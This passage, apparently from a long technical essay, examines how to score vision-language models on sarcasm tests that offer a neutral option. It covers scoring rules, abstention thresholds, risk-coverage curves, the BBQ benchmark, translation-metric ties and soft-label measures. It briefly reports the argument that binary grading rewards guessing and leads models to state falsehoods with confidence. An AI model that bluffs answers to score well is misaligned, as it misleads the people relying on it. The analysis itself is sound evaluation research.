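where "yes" means that a caption is sarcastic about its image. Their test compares sarcastic captions with captions that simply don't match the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), answered "yes" to only 13.9% of the sarcastic pairs, so its forced answers were almost useless. Yet its scores ranked a sarcastic pair above a mismatched one 90% of the time. The model's preference for "no" had hidden most of what its probabilities contained. Some of that ranking may reflect writing style, since the sarcastic captions came from social media and a model wrote the others. A classifier that saw only the captions told the two kinds apart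 almost perfectly.

The score s shows how far the model leans, but a value near zero is as hard to interpret as a confidence of 0.5. The designer can avoid this problem by using separate prompts to score how well a sarcastic reading and a literal reading fit. Two high scores mean that both readings hold. The designer has to keep both numbers, because recording only which is larger gives scores of 0.9 and 0.8 the same "sarcastic" label as 0.9 and 0.1.

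| Format | "Both readings hold" | "I am unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced label | No | No |
| Label with a neutral option | Only if the prompt defines "neutral" this way | Only if the prompt defines "neutral" this way |
| Confidence score | No | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | No | Yes, as mixed answers |
| Probabilities of the label words | No | Yes, as nearly equal probabilities |
| Separate score for each reading | Yes, as two high scores | Partly, as two low or middling scores |

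A structured answer can record both states explicitly. *Eigenmood Space* (2026), a study of Persian poetry, let Gemini 2.5 Flash give a verse several labels, each with its own confidence, or set a separate flag to abstain. The model abstained on 22.2% of 61,573 verses, and the study did not count an abstention as evidence against any label. A sarcasm prompt could use the same structure with two labels.

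### Twelve models with and without a neutral option

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, compared four tasks on the same items: a forced label, a label with a neutral option, a score for the sarcastic reading and a score for the literal one. They ran 12 open vision-language models, with about 2 to 76 billion parameters, on 2,409 image-text pairs. Of these, 1,037 had the gold label "sarcastic" and 1,372 had "non-sarcastic". For each task, they used three prompts that differed only in wording and took the majority answer.

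The pairs are the test set of MMSD2.0, a collection of tweets with pictures. In the original MMSD, tweets without a tag such as #sarcasm went straight into the non-sarcastic class. For MMSD2.0, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023) removed hashtags and emoji from the texts and had people relabel the non-sarcastic class. Annotators could answer "undecided", but three experts then settled those cases. About 8% of the relabelled tweets were changed to "sarcastic". When a new annotator rechecked 1,000 items, kappa was 0.81. Nobody relabelled the tweets that were already in the sarcastic class, so most "sarcastic" labels still come from the tags people put on their own tweets, while the "non-sarcastic" labels come from readers.

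With only two labels, the two largest models did best, matching 77% and 78% of the gold labels. Six of the 12 models scored below the 57% that a model would get by always answering "non-sarcastic". One of them, InternVL2-8B, labeled every pair sarcastic.

Use of the neutral option varied enormously. The share of pairs left without a "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic" label ranged from 0.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 61% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Five models produced 90% of these undecided results:

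| Model | "Non-sarcastic" answers with two labels | "Non-sarcastic" answers with three labels | Undecided pairs | Share of undecided pairs with a "non-sarcastic" gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 295 | 7 | 787 | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1,304 | 1 | 1,475 | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1,173 | 287 | 1,124 | 60% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1,487 | 828 | 636 | 77% |
| InternVL2-76B | 1,305 | 781 | 518 | 77% |

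(The counts follow from the published percentages. "Undecided" includes any pair for which the three prompts gave three different answers.)

No pair was neutral for all 12 models, which Chen and colleagues interpret as inconsistency between models. But only five pairs were neutral for LLaVA-1.5-13B and only six for InternVL2-8B, so an overlap of zero was almost inevitable. Comparing the five models in the table would be more informative. If they had chosen independently, about 13 pairs would be neutral for all five. A much larger overlap would suggest that the models were responding to something in the pairs themselves.

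Most neutral answers were on pairs labelled non-sarcastic. This is partly because 57% of the test set has that label, but the share was above 57% for all five models in the table, and well above it for four of them.

The two scoring tasks gave very different pictures of the same tweets. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as sarcastic if the sarcastic reading scored above 0.5 or, in the other task, if the literal reading scored below 0.5. These are the shares counted as sarcastic:

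| Model | Forced label | Scoring the sarcastic reading | Scoring the literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46% | 99% | under 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16% | 100% | under 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38% | 63% | 12% |
| InternVL2-76B | 46% | 52% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11% | 4% | 95% |

Most models tended to support whichever reading the prompt asked about. LLaVA-1.5-13B almost never ended up undecided when "neutral" was available, yet it gave both readings a score of at least 0.5 on more than 99% of pairs. The prompts may have encouraged this by telling the model to look for and elaborate on one kind of reading, although they also let it report that the reading was implausible. The two largest models were less affected by which reading the prompt asked about. Llama-3.2-11B gave both readings low scores on at least 91% of pairs, which is hard to believe for ordinary tweets. Separate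 scores can show that both readings hold, but these models often did not use them that way.

Chen and colleagues also classed a pair as neutral when its two scores pointed to different labels, and compared these pairs with those each model had directly labeled neutral. The two sets overlapped well for Qwen2-VL-7B, so the researchers suggest that this model is better at identifying neutral items. But its scores conflicted on at least 98% of all pairs, so almost any set of neutral answers would have overlapped with the conflicting pairs.

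### What a neutral answer may mean

Chen and colleagues conclude that models frequently detect ambiguous cases and that two-way labels are therefore too limited. Human ratings of other datasets support their conclusion about labels. Their claim about models is unproven, because they collected no new human ratings and so cannot show that people find the same pairs ambiguous.

Qwen2-VL-7B's answers suggest a different explanation. When "neutral" became available, its "sarcastic" answers fell only from 1,105 to 933, while its "non-sarcastic" answers fell from 1,304 to one. It is implausible that nearly every sincere tweet in the test is ambiguous, so the model probably used "neutral" for text with no particular tone, as in sentiment analysis, where it means neither positive nor negative. The published prompt mentions ambiguity several times but never defines "neutral". The toxicity judges that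 rated sentences from −3 to 3 may also have misunderstood the word.

Neutral answers can also come from weak models. Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.6-7B were among the five models that answered "neutral" most often, and they were also among the six that did worse than always giving the same answer when they had only two labels. They may have failed to understand tweets that any informed reader would find clear.

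Merely offering a third option can change the answers too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu et al., 2025) tested three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, on logic questions whose answers were definitely true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it for 15% to 69% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. They chose unrelated words such as "Cerulean" nearly as often, and in one model's explanation, the word served "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

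Ling and colleagues argue that the models could often solve the problems they had declined. Without the "Unknown" option, they got about 66% of these right. Guessing would give 50%, so this result is consistent with knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. The option seems to make models readier to express doubt, and some of that doubt is justified. Instruction-tuned versions of larger models in one family were much less affected. The experiments didn't include sarcasm, but sarcasm tests use the same kind of two-way question.

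To tell which explanation is right, a designer needs readers' response sets for the same pairs. If a model detects ambiguity, its neutral answers should be concentrated on pairs for which many readers accept both labels. The "undecided" answers that Qin and colleagues collected would be a good first comparison, although they cover only tweets that the original dataset labelled non-sarcastic.

The sarcastic class needs checking as well. Mukhametsharip and colleagues had two annotators judge 400 image-caption pairs, including sarcastic ones from the MMSD2.0 training set. Agreement between the annotators was 0.52 (kappa), and their answers matched the gold label on only 71.5% of the sarcastic pairs. People evidently doubt many of the sarcastic labels, even though the models in Chen and colleagues' study answered "neutral" less often for that class.

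Clear-cut items would help rule out the other explanations. If a model labels a plain description of a bus "neutral", it is probably using the word to mean "no tone". The designer could then replace "neutral" with two options, "both readings are reasonable" and "cannot tell", and see which one the model chooses. Another run with an unrelated word as the third option would show how often the model picks a third option regardless of its meaning. To test for missing information, the designer could add context that settles the matter for human readers. If the model lacked only that information, it should then choose one of the two labels.

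"Neutral" may not be the best answer even when a model correctly detects that readers would disagree. Khurana and colleagues argue that models should handle an unclear remark differently from a clear one that divides readers. For "I hate boomers", a useful answer would describe what readers disagree about.

### Choosing one reading silently

Models can also settle on one reading when nothing in the prompt forces them to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model choosing one of a term's several legitimate interpretations without the discussion people would normally have to decide between them. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but the person who asked can't tell that from a yes or no.

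Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that people and institutions do the same. They worry more about models because one system may answer a huge number of such questions, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no way to appeal. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often models choose a single interpretation. The argument implies that agreement among models is poor evidence that a remark is clear, since they may all have chosen the same reading of an ambiguous remark.

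In an example from Chen and colleagues, a tweet labelled sarcastic linked Valentine's Day to a picture of a car under repair. Given two labels, Qwen2-VL-72B answered "non-sarcastic" with high confidence. Given three, it answered "neutral". When a prompt asked for a sarcastic reading, it described an ironic contrast between romance and car maintenance. The forced answer and its confidence score gave no sign of that reading. This is one hand-picked case, though, and the model may have produced the sarcastic reading only because the prompt asked for it.

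Fixed answer options might also push models toward literal readings more than they push people. In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy tested GPT-4, o3 and a small group of people on 448 questions about short stories. Each story had two versions that ended with the same remark, sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. GPT-4 got 84.8% of the closed questions right and 89.3% of the open ones.

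The abstract says people did equally well on both kinds of question, but the main text says everyone did worse on the closed ones. GPT-4's two scores also match those reported for detecting sarcasm and understanding the stories, which may be a reporting error. The human participants were not native speakers, and o3 beat them by up to 2.8 percentage points on closed questions about sarcasm. The study is therefore weak evidence that fixed options hurt models more than people, and o3's results give little reason to expect a large effect in stronger models.

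### Tests of newer models

The models that Chen and colleagues tested are now old, as are those in *SarcasmBench*, where GPT-4 was the best of the language models but did worse overall than smaller models trained on sarcasm data. Many newer papers also test old or small models. *Focus on What You Need* (October 2026) compares its method with GPT-4V and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni-30B without further training reached a macro-F1 of 63% on English television dialogue and 65% on Chinese stand-up comedy, while a simple classifier trained on each dataset reached 70% and 74%.

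Other results are much better. In *PragMatch*, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B classified single pairs with 86.5% accuracy, though it got all three captions for an image right only 63.7% of the time. On a set of hard sarcastic posts in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), recall ranged from 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.6% for GPT-5 Nano. One model's failure at sarcasm is therefore weak evidence about what another can do, even if the two were released at about the same time.

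*SarcasmReasoner* and *PragMatch* both used two labels, and *PragMatch* excluded any answer without a valid "yes" or "no". No test of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have given them a neutral option for sarcasm, so we don't know whether they would use it for remarks that readers disagree about. The choice of task still affects results for recent models. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) tested five models, including Kimi-K3, for bias in their responses to ironic text. It found an effect on two measures, but the effect reversed direction for three of the models when they had to estimate social consensus instead.

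## Scoring answers that the gold labels do not contain

If a test offers a neutral option but its gold labels are binary, no gold label can match a neutral answer. The designer has to decide how to score neutral answers, and this decision can change a model's score by more than 40 percentage points.

### The rules in one formula

In such a test, coverage, c, is the share of items on which the model gives one of the two gold labels. Selective accuracy, a, is the share of those answers that match the item's gold label. The model therefore gets a share ca of all items right and c(1 − a) wrong, and labels the remaining 1 − c neutral.

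| Treatment of a neutral answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop the item | a |
| Count it as wrong | ca |
| Give half credit | ca + (1 − c) / 2 |
| Convert it to one of the two labels | ca + q(1 − c) |
| Charge a fixed cost d | ca + (1 − d)(1 − c) |

Here q is the share of neutral items that have the chosen label as their gold label. The penalty d for a neutral answer is a fraction of the penalty for a wrong label, so with d = 0.2, five neutral answers carry the same total penalty as one wrong label.

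All five rules give each neutral answer some credit k, so the score is ca + k(1 − c). Dropping neutral answers is the case where k = a, since ca + a(1 − c) = a. It therefore assumes that the model would have done as well on the items it skipped as on those it answered, which favors models that skip hard items.

### One set of answers, six scores

Chen and colleagues left neutral answers out when they compared their 12 models with the gold labels, but their published percentages are detailed enough to apply the other rules. With three labels available, Qwen2-VL-7B gave 934 definite answers, of which 667 matched the gold label. Of the 1,475 undecided pairs, all treated as neutral here, 371 had the gold label "sarcastic" and 1,104 "non-sarcastic". The scores for this model, two others and an imaginary model that always answers "neutral" are:

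| Treatment of neutral answers | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Always neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 71.4% | 80.2% | 65.0% | undefined |
| Wrong | 27.7% | 59.0% | 64.9% | 0% |
| Half credit | 58.3% | 72.2% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Converted to "non-sarcastic" | 73.5% | 79.4% | 65.1% | 57.0% |
| Converted to "sarcastic" | 43.1% | 65.0% | 64.9% | 43.0% |
| Fixed cost of 0.2 | 76.7% | 80.1% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

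In the paper's results, the column headed "Correctness" gives coverage, and the next column, headed "Accuracy", gives selective accuracy. This conflicts with the paper's own definition of correctness as the proportion of correct classifications among the definite ones. In the results for two labels, the "Correctness" column shows 100% for every model, including one with an accuracy of 43%. The 38.8% listed for Qwen2-VL-7B is therefore the share of pairs on which it gave a definite answer, not the share of those answers that were correct.

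The model's 71.4% accuracy after dropping the neutral pairs is almost meaningless, because it answered "sarcastic" for 933 of the remaining 934 pairs. Dropping the neutral pairs also raised the share with the gold label "sarcastic" from 43.0% to 71.3%. Always answering "sarcastic" would have got 666 of the 934 pairs right, one fewer than the model.

F1 for the sarcastic class overstates the model's performance even more. Dropping the neutral answers removes every sarcastic pair that the model failed to recognise, so its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.83. Counting the neutral answers as "non-sarcastic" restores those 371 missed pairs and lowers F1 to 0.68. Macro-F1 does reveal the problem, since it is only 0.42 after the neutral answers are dropped. The model recognised only one of the 268 remaining non-sarcastic pairs.

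A simple safeguard is to compare selective accuracy with the accuracy of the best constant answer on the same items. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 80.2%, well above the constant answer's 50.3%. The combined vote of all 12 models produced a definite label for 465 pairs and matched the gold label on 352 of them (75.7%), but always answering "sarcastic" would also have matched 352.

The choice of rule also changes the ranking of the 12 models. When neutral answers are dropped, Qwen2-VL-72B ranks first and LLaVA-1.5-13B fifth. When they count as wrong, LLaVA-1.5-13B ranks first, Qwen2-VL-72B ranks fifth, and Qwen2-VL-7B falls from third to last. Qwen2-VL-72B is ahead of LLaVA-1.5-13B whenever a neutral answer earns more than about 0.22 of a point. LLaVA-1.5-13B ranks first when neutral answers count as wrong because it left only five pairs neutral. With two labels, it matched 60% of the gold labels, while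 Qwen2-VL-72B matched 78%.

### What each rule rewards

Dropping "neutral" answers from the score lets a model reach 100% by labeling only the remark it is most confident about and answering "neutral" to everything else. Selective accuracy is therefore useful only when reported with coverage, the share of remarks the model labels.

Counting neutral answers as wrong rewards guessing. If Qwen2-VL-7B had tossed a coin for each of its 1,475 neutral pairs, its expected score would have risen from 27.7% to 58.3%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that guessing beats declining to answer on any test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Declining always earns zero, while an answer with any chance of being right earns more than zero on average. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined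 gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, because developers tune models to do well on such tests.

Half credit for a neutral answer equals the average score from a coin toss, so it removes the benefit of blind guessing but not of informed guessing. If a model gives the label "sarcastic" a 55% probability, its expected score is 0.55 points for choosing that label and 0.50 for answering "neutral". With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so half credit reduces the penalty for answering "neutral" but never makes it the higher-scoring choice on average.

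Converting neutral answers to one label makes sense when the application has a default. If a website removes only the posts that a detector flags as toxic, a neutral answer leaves a post up, just as "not toxic" would, so counting neutral as "not toxic" measures what the website does. Without such a default, the choice of label is arbitrary, and choosing the more common label gives a better score even though the model's answers are the same. The imaginary model that always answers "neutral" gets 57.0% if its answers are converted to the more common label and 43.0% if they are converted to the other.

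Conversion can also help show how a model uses "neutral". With its neutral answers converted to "non-sarcastic", Qwen2-VL-7B scores 73.5%, up from 70.5% with only two labels. With the third option, it gave 50 fewer correct "sarcastic" answers but also 122 fewer false alarms. This fits the earlier suspicion that the model used "neutral" for tweets with no particular tone.

A fixed penalty below 0.5 for neutral answers can make them worth more than an informed guess. The penalty can also be too small. At 0.2, a model that always answers "neutral" scores 80.0%, practically the same as Qwen2-VL-72B. Designers who use this rule should always publish the score of an always-neutral model alongside the other models' scores.

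### When to decline

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, gives the best policy for a classifier that may decline to answer at a fixed cost. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs d, which is less than 0.5. Let p be the probability that the gold label is "sarcastic". Answering "sarcastic" then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and answering "not sarcastic" has an expected cost of p. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write the rule for two labels in a form equivalent to this:

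| Probability of "sarcastic" | Best response |
|---|---|
| p > 1 − d | "sarcastic" |
| d ≤ p ≤ 1 − d | decline |
| p < d | "not sarcastic" |

With d = 0.2, the classifier should give a label only when it is more than 80% sure. At d = 0.5, the middle range shrinks to p = 0.5, so half credit gives the classifier little reason to decline. The value of d can be based on the application. If a person needs one minute to review a neutral case and a wrong label causes five minutes of work, d is 0.2.

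Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for general benchmarks. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. This is Chow's rule in other units, with t = 1 − d. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula).

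They would also state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. If the prompt omits the penalty, a cautious model may win under one threshold and a bold model under another, and neither can adapt. Stating the penalty lets the same model be bold or cautious as required, and a designer can then run the test at several thresholds to see whether the model makes fewer errors as the penalty rises. The three-label prompt that Chen and colleagues published did not explain how a neutral answer would be scored, so their results show how readily each model answers "neutral" but little about how well it can weigh the risk of an error.

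Chow's rule depends on how predictable the gold label is, which can change even when the level of disagreement among readers does not. Suppose 60% of readers find a remark sarcastic, and a model estimates this proportion exactly. If the gold label is the majority vote of seven random readers, it will be "sarcastic" 71% of the time, so with d = 0.2 the model should decline. If 25 readers vote, it will be "sarcastic" 85% of the time, so the model should answer "sarcastic", even though readers disagree just as much about the remark. A well-chosen penalty for declining can train a model to avoid labels it is likely to get wrong, but it does not reward the model for reporting that readers disagree.

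### Comparing models across levels of coverage

With a neutral option, each model has one coverage value and one selective accuracy value, which makes models hard to compare when one answers 74% of items and another answers nearly all of them. If the models also give confidence scores, a designer can rank each model's answers by confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. Plotting these rates against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. An accuracy-reject curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of items rejected.

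Suppose a model labels ten remarks and, ranking them from most to least confident, gets the third, seventh, ninth and tenth wrong. Its error rate is 0 at 20% coverage, 20% at 50% coverage and 40% at full coverage. Another model might make the same number of mistakes, but all among its most confident answers. Both models are equally accurate at full coverage, but only the first becomes more accurate by declining to label the remarks it is least confident about.

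Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If the area for ten remarks is calculated as the average error rate over the ten levels of coverage, a single mistake adds 0.29 to it when ranked first by confidence and 0.19 when ranked second.

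Traub and colleagues recommend dividing the number of accepted mistakes by all items instead of by the accepted items, which gives c(1 − a) in the notation used here. The same mistake then adds 0.10 in first place and 0.09 in second. They compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets from image-classification and similar benchmarks, and their measure substantially changed the rankings on five. For a fixed level of coverage, they still consider the ordinary selective error rate appropriate, since it shows how far a user can trust an answer the system has given.

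The models in the sarcasm study gave a confidence score with every label, so someone with the raw output could compare Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.5-13B at the same coverage. The curve should also show the share of sarcastic items at each point. Otherwise, a model whose accuracy rises because it keeps only sarcastic items, as Qwen2-VL-7B's did, will appear to have good judgment.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys another kind of check, which tests whether the rejected items are the ones the model would have got wrong. The sarcasm study allows this check too, because every model labelled the same pairs with and without a neutral option. If a model's forced labels were wrong much more often on the pairs it called neutral than on the rest, its neutral answers did identify likely errors. Those pairs could still be either ambiguous or merely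 too hard for the model.

### Not knowing and judging that an item is open

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. In novelty rejection, the item is too unlike the training data, as when a remark mentions a footballer who never appears there. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right label from the features it has. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same distinction. Ambiguity rejection can occur because the classes really overlap or because the model is too simple to separate them. Only overlap resembles a remark that competent readers could label either way, but the classifier's output is the same in all three cases.

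The argument about guessing also doesn't settle how to score such a remark. Kalai and colleagues mainly consider questions that have a correct answer, such as a person's birthday. They set aside cases that depend on context outside the prompt, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which also criticises benchmarks for rewarding guesses, distinguishes what a model doesn't know from "inherent ambiguity".

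The two cases call for different scores. "I don't know" is an honest reply about a birthday, but the right date is better, so it makes sense to give the reply less credit than a correct answer. If a remark really is open, "both readings are reasonable" is the correct answer, and a single label leaves out part of the truth. With the separate options suggested earlier, a designer can charge a fixed cost for "cannot tell" and give full credit for "both readings are reasonable" where it is justified. (Deciding where it is justified takes evidence of how human readers split.)

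### A bias test in which "unknown" can be correct

Tests of social bias already include questions whose gold label is a neutral answer. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet the new members of a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The scene doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, which makes "unknown" wrong. The dataset uses ten equivalent expressions for "unknown", such as "cannot be determined", to avoid relying on one word.

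Before accepting a template, Parrish and colleagues showed a sample question from each of its four conditions to five annotators, and at least four had to agree with the gold label. On 300 questions from the finished set, individual annotators chose the gold label 95.7% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 99.7% of the time. People can evidently agree that a text leaves a question open, at least when it was written to do so. A sarcasm test could copy this design by showing a remark such as "Wow, they are such a great community" once on its own and once after a conversation that makes its meaning clear.

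Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two kinds of scene, so a model that always answers "unknown" gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. Later papers, including *MASCRDM* (2026) and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), keep this separation. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* uses it to check that a method for reducing bias doesn't push models into answering "unknown" when the text gives the answer.

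The benchmark's bias score shows another way to deal with dropped answers. It starts with

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1,

which runs from −1, when every definite answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one follows it. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 open questions and follows the stereotype in nine of the other ten. Its score is 0.80. A second model answers "unknown" only ten times and follows the stereotype in 72 of its other 90 answers, which gives 0.60. The first model looks more biased, although it gave nine stereotyped answers and the second gave 72.

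Parrish and colleagues therefore multiply the score by the error rate on questions whose correct answer is "unknown". This gives 0.08 for the first model and 0.54 for the second. A model that almost always answers "unknown" can now score near zero, so the score needs to be reported with a measure of performance on the clear questions. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), which examines what it calls "vacuous neutrality" in small language models, uses F1 for this instead of accuracy.

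### Removing neutral items, and ties in translation

In sentiment analysis, by contrast, test designers traditionally remove neutral items before any model sees them. The two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used set of sentences from film reviews, leaves out sentences that people rated neutral and keeps 1,821 of the 2,210 in the test set. Every model is then tested on the same items, which is fairer than letting each model skip difficult ones. But the score describes only text with a clear sentiment, and it does not penalize a model that wrongly assigns strong feeling to neutral sentences. Removing every disputed remark from a sarcasm test would have the same drawback.

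Machine translation researchers have tried several scoring rules for a closely related problem. They test automatic metrics, which score translations, by checking whether a metric ranks pairs of translations in the same order as human experts. Sometimes the metric produces a tie by giving both translations the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes how an annual competition for such metrics changed its treatment of these ties. The competition counted them as wrong in 2010 and dropped them in 2013. In 2014 it kept them in the total but gave them zero points, halfway between the scores for a correct ranking and a reversed one.

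Counting ties as wrong rewards guessing, just as counting neutral answers as wrong does. GEMBA-GPT-4, a metric that asked GPT-4 for a score, produced ties for about 70% of English-to-German pairs. It ranked 15th of 18 when ties counted as wrong, but first under the rule that the competition used in 2021 and 2022. MaTESe, another metric, saw its score under the 2010 rule rise from −0.46 to about 0.15 when the researchers broke its many ties at random.

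Dropping sentences also distorted the results. The newer rule excluded a source sentence from the average whenever a metric gave all of its translations the same score. The researchers rounded the scores of Metric-X, one of the best metrics, into a few broad bands. This created ties on the difficult sentences, which removed them from the average and improved Metric-X's result by a wide margin. In the competition's own data, MaTESe had beaten Metric-X, but MaTESe's result covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281.

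Deutsch and colleagues recommend keeping every pair and counting a metric's tie as correct if the human scores are also tied, as they were for 53% of the English-to-German pairs. Some metrics almost never produce exact ties, so the researchers also treat small differences between scores as ties and choose the best cutoff for each metric. GEMBA-GPT-4 then ranks sixth. The best metric scores 60.5%, compared with 53.4% for an uninformative metric that ties every pair. The cutoffs may not work on new data. For Chinese-to-English translations, the best cutoff for one year's data did not suit the next year's, which contained many more human ties.

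A sarcasm test could likewise treat confidence scores close to 0.5 as neutral answers. But there would be no way yet to check which of those answers were correct, because two-way gold labels record every close vote as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", while the translation data keep the human ties.

### Replies that fit none of the options

Sometimes a model's reply contains neither a label nor a neutral answer. It may discuss both readings without choosing one, or use a word such as "teasing" that isn't on the list. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, accuracy on the bias questions requires an exact match with the expected answer. Such a strict rule can mark a correct judgment wrong because of its wording. Parrish and colleagues first allowed for differences in punctuation and spelling, then excluded the three replies that still matched no option.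 These made up only 0.005% of the data, so excluding them could hardly affect the results.

Some models fail much more often. In the two tasks where Chen and colleagues asked for scores and offered no neutral option, SmolVLM, one of their three smallest models, had a definite result on only 64% and 61% of the pairs. The other two small models had one on at least 94%. The most likely explanation is missing predictions, which the paper says some models left when they failed to follow instructions. Counting these gaps as neutral answers would credit the model with recognising ambiguity when it had only failed to produce a usable number.

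When a reply was too long, the researchers retried with a lower word limit, going down from 150 in steps of ten, and then increased the randomness until the model produced a valid answer. Retrying increases coverage, but an answer that appears only after many attempts may differ from the model's usual answer. A designer who retries should also report how many first replies were usable.

Refusals need separate treatment because they usually depend on what the item says. Suppose a toxicity test has 100 posts, 40 of them toxic. A model refuses to label the 20 most offensive posts and correctly identifies 16 of the other 20 toxic ones. If the scorer drops the refusals, recall is 16 / 20 = 80%, but this excludes the most offensive posts. If refusals count as misses, recall is 16 / 40 = 40%. If the website using the model hides any post the model refuses to label, the 20 refusals work as correct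 answers, and recall is 36 / 40 = 90%. The best scoring method depends on what the website does with a refusal, so the test designer should choose it before running the test and publish the number of refusals for each gold label.

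## Scoring a model against the spread of human judgments

Neutral answers are hard to score partly because a two-way gold label doesn't show how the annotators voted. A designer who has kept the votes can ask the model what share of readers would call a remark sarcastic, then compare the answer with the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each category. The 25 later votes on the creationist reply give it a soft label of 0.48 "sarcastic" and 0.52 "not sarcastic", so a model that predicts an even split is off by only 0.02.

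The designer still has to choose how to measure the gap between predicted and observed shares, and the usual measures can rank the same predictions differently.

### Cross-entropy, Brier score and Manhattan distance

For one item, let h be the share of annotators who chose a label and m the share that the model predicts for it. Three common measures add up a quantity over the labels:

Cross-entropy = −Σ h ln m

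Brier score = Σ (m − h)²

Manhattan distance = Σ |m − h|

The score for a whole test is the average over its items, and lower is better. With two labels, Manhattan distance is twice the gap between the predicted and observed shares, so a distance of 0.40 means the model was off by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score penalizes large errors more heavily than Manhattan distance does. Suppose one model is off by 10 points on each of five remarks, while another is exact on four and off by 50 points on the fifth. Each model's Manhattan distances total 1.0, but the Brier scores total 0.10 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside the other two measures because it is especially sensitive to overconfident predictions.

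Cross-entropy is easy to misread. Compare a perfect prediction on an evenly split remark with a poor prediction on a unanimous one:

| Votes and prediction | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers split 50 to 50, model predicts 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| All readers choose "sarcastic", model predicts 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Cross-entropy makes the perfect prediction look almost twice as bad as the poor one because the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, −Σ h ln h, which is 0 for a unanimous remark and 0.693 for an even split. Subtracting that entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the perfect prediction and 0.357 for the poor one.

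The problem affects comparisons between items or datasets, but not between two models tested on the same items, because the entropy of the votes adds the same amount to both scores. A more serious weakness is that cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability a model gives to a label that raters chose approaches zero. If one of five raters calls a remark sarcastic and the model gave that label a probability of 0.001, that vote adds 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.4 to the item's score, even if the rater clicked the wrong button.

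### How Manhattan distance rewards overconfidence

Manhattan distance has the opposite flaw. It can score an exaggerated prediction better than the true share, because the observed share is only an estimate from a few raters.

Suppose that 60% of all readers would call a remark sarcastic, but the dataset has one rater per item. The observed share is then 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. If the model predicts m for "sarcastic", its expected Manhattan distance is

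0.6 × 2(1 − m) + 0.4 × 2m = 1.2 − 0.4m,

which is lowest at m = 1. These are the expected scores for several predictions:

| Predicted share | Manhattan distance | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 (the true share) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.778 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | infinite |

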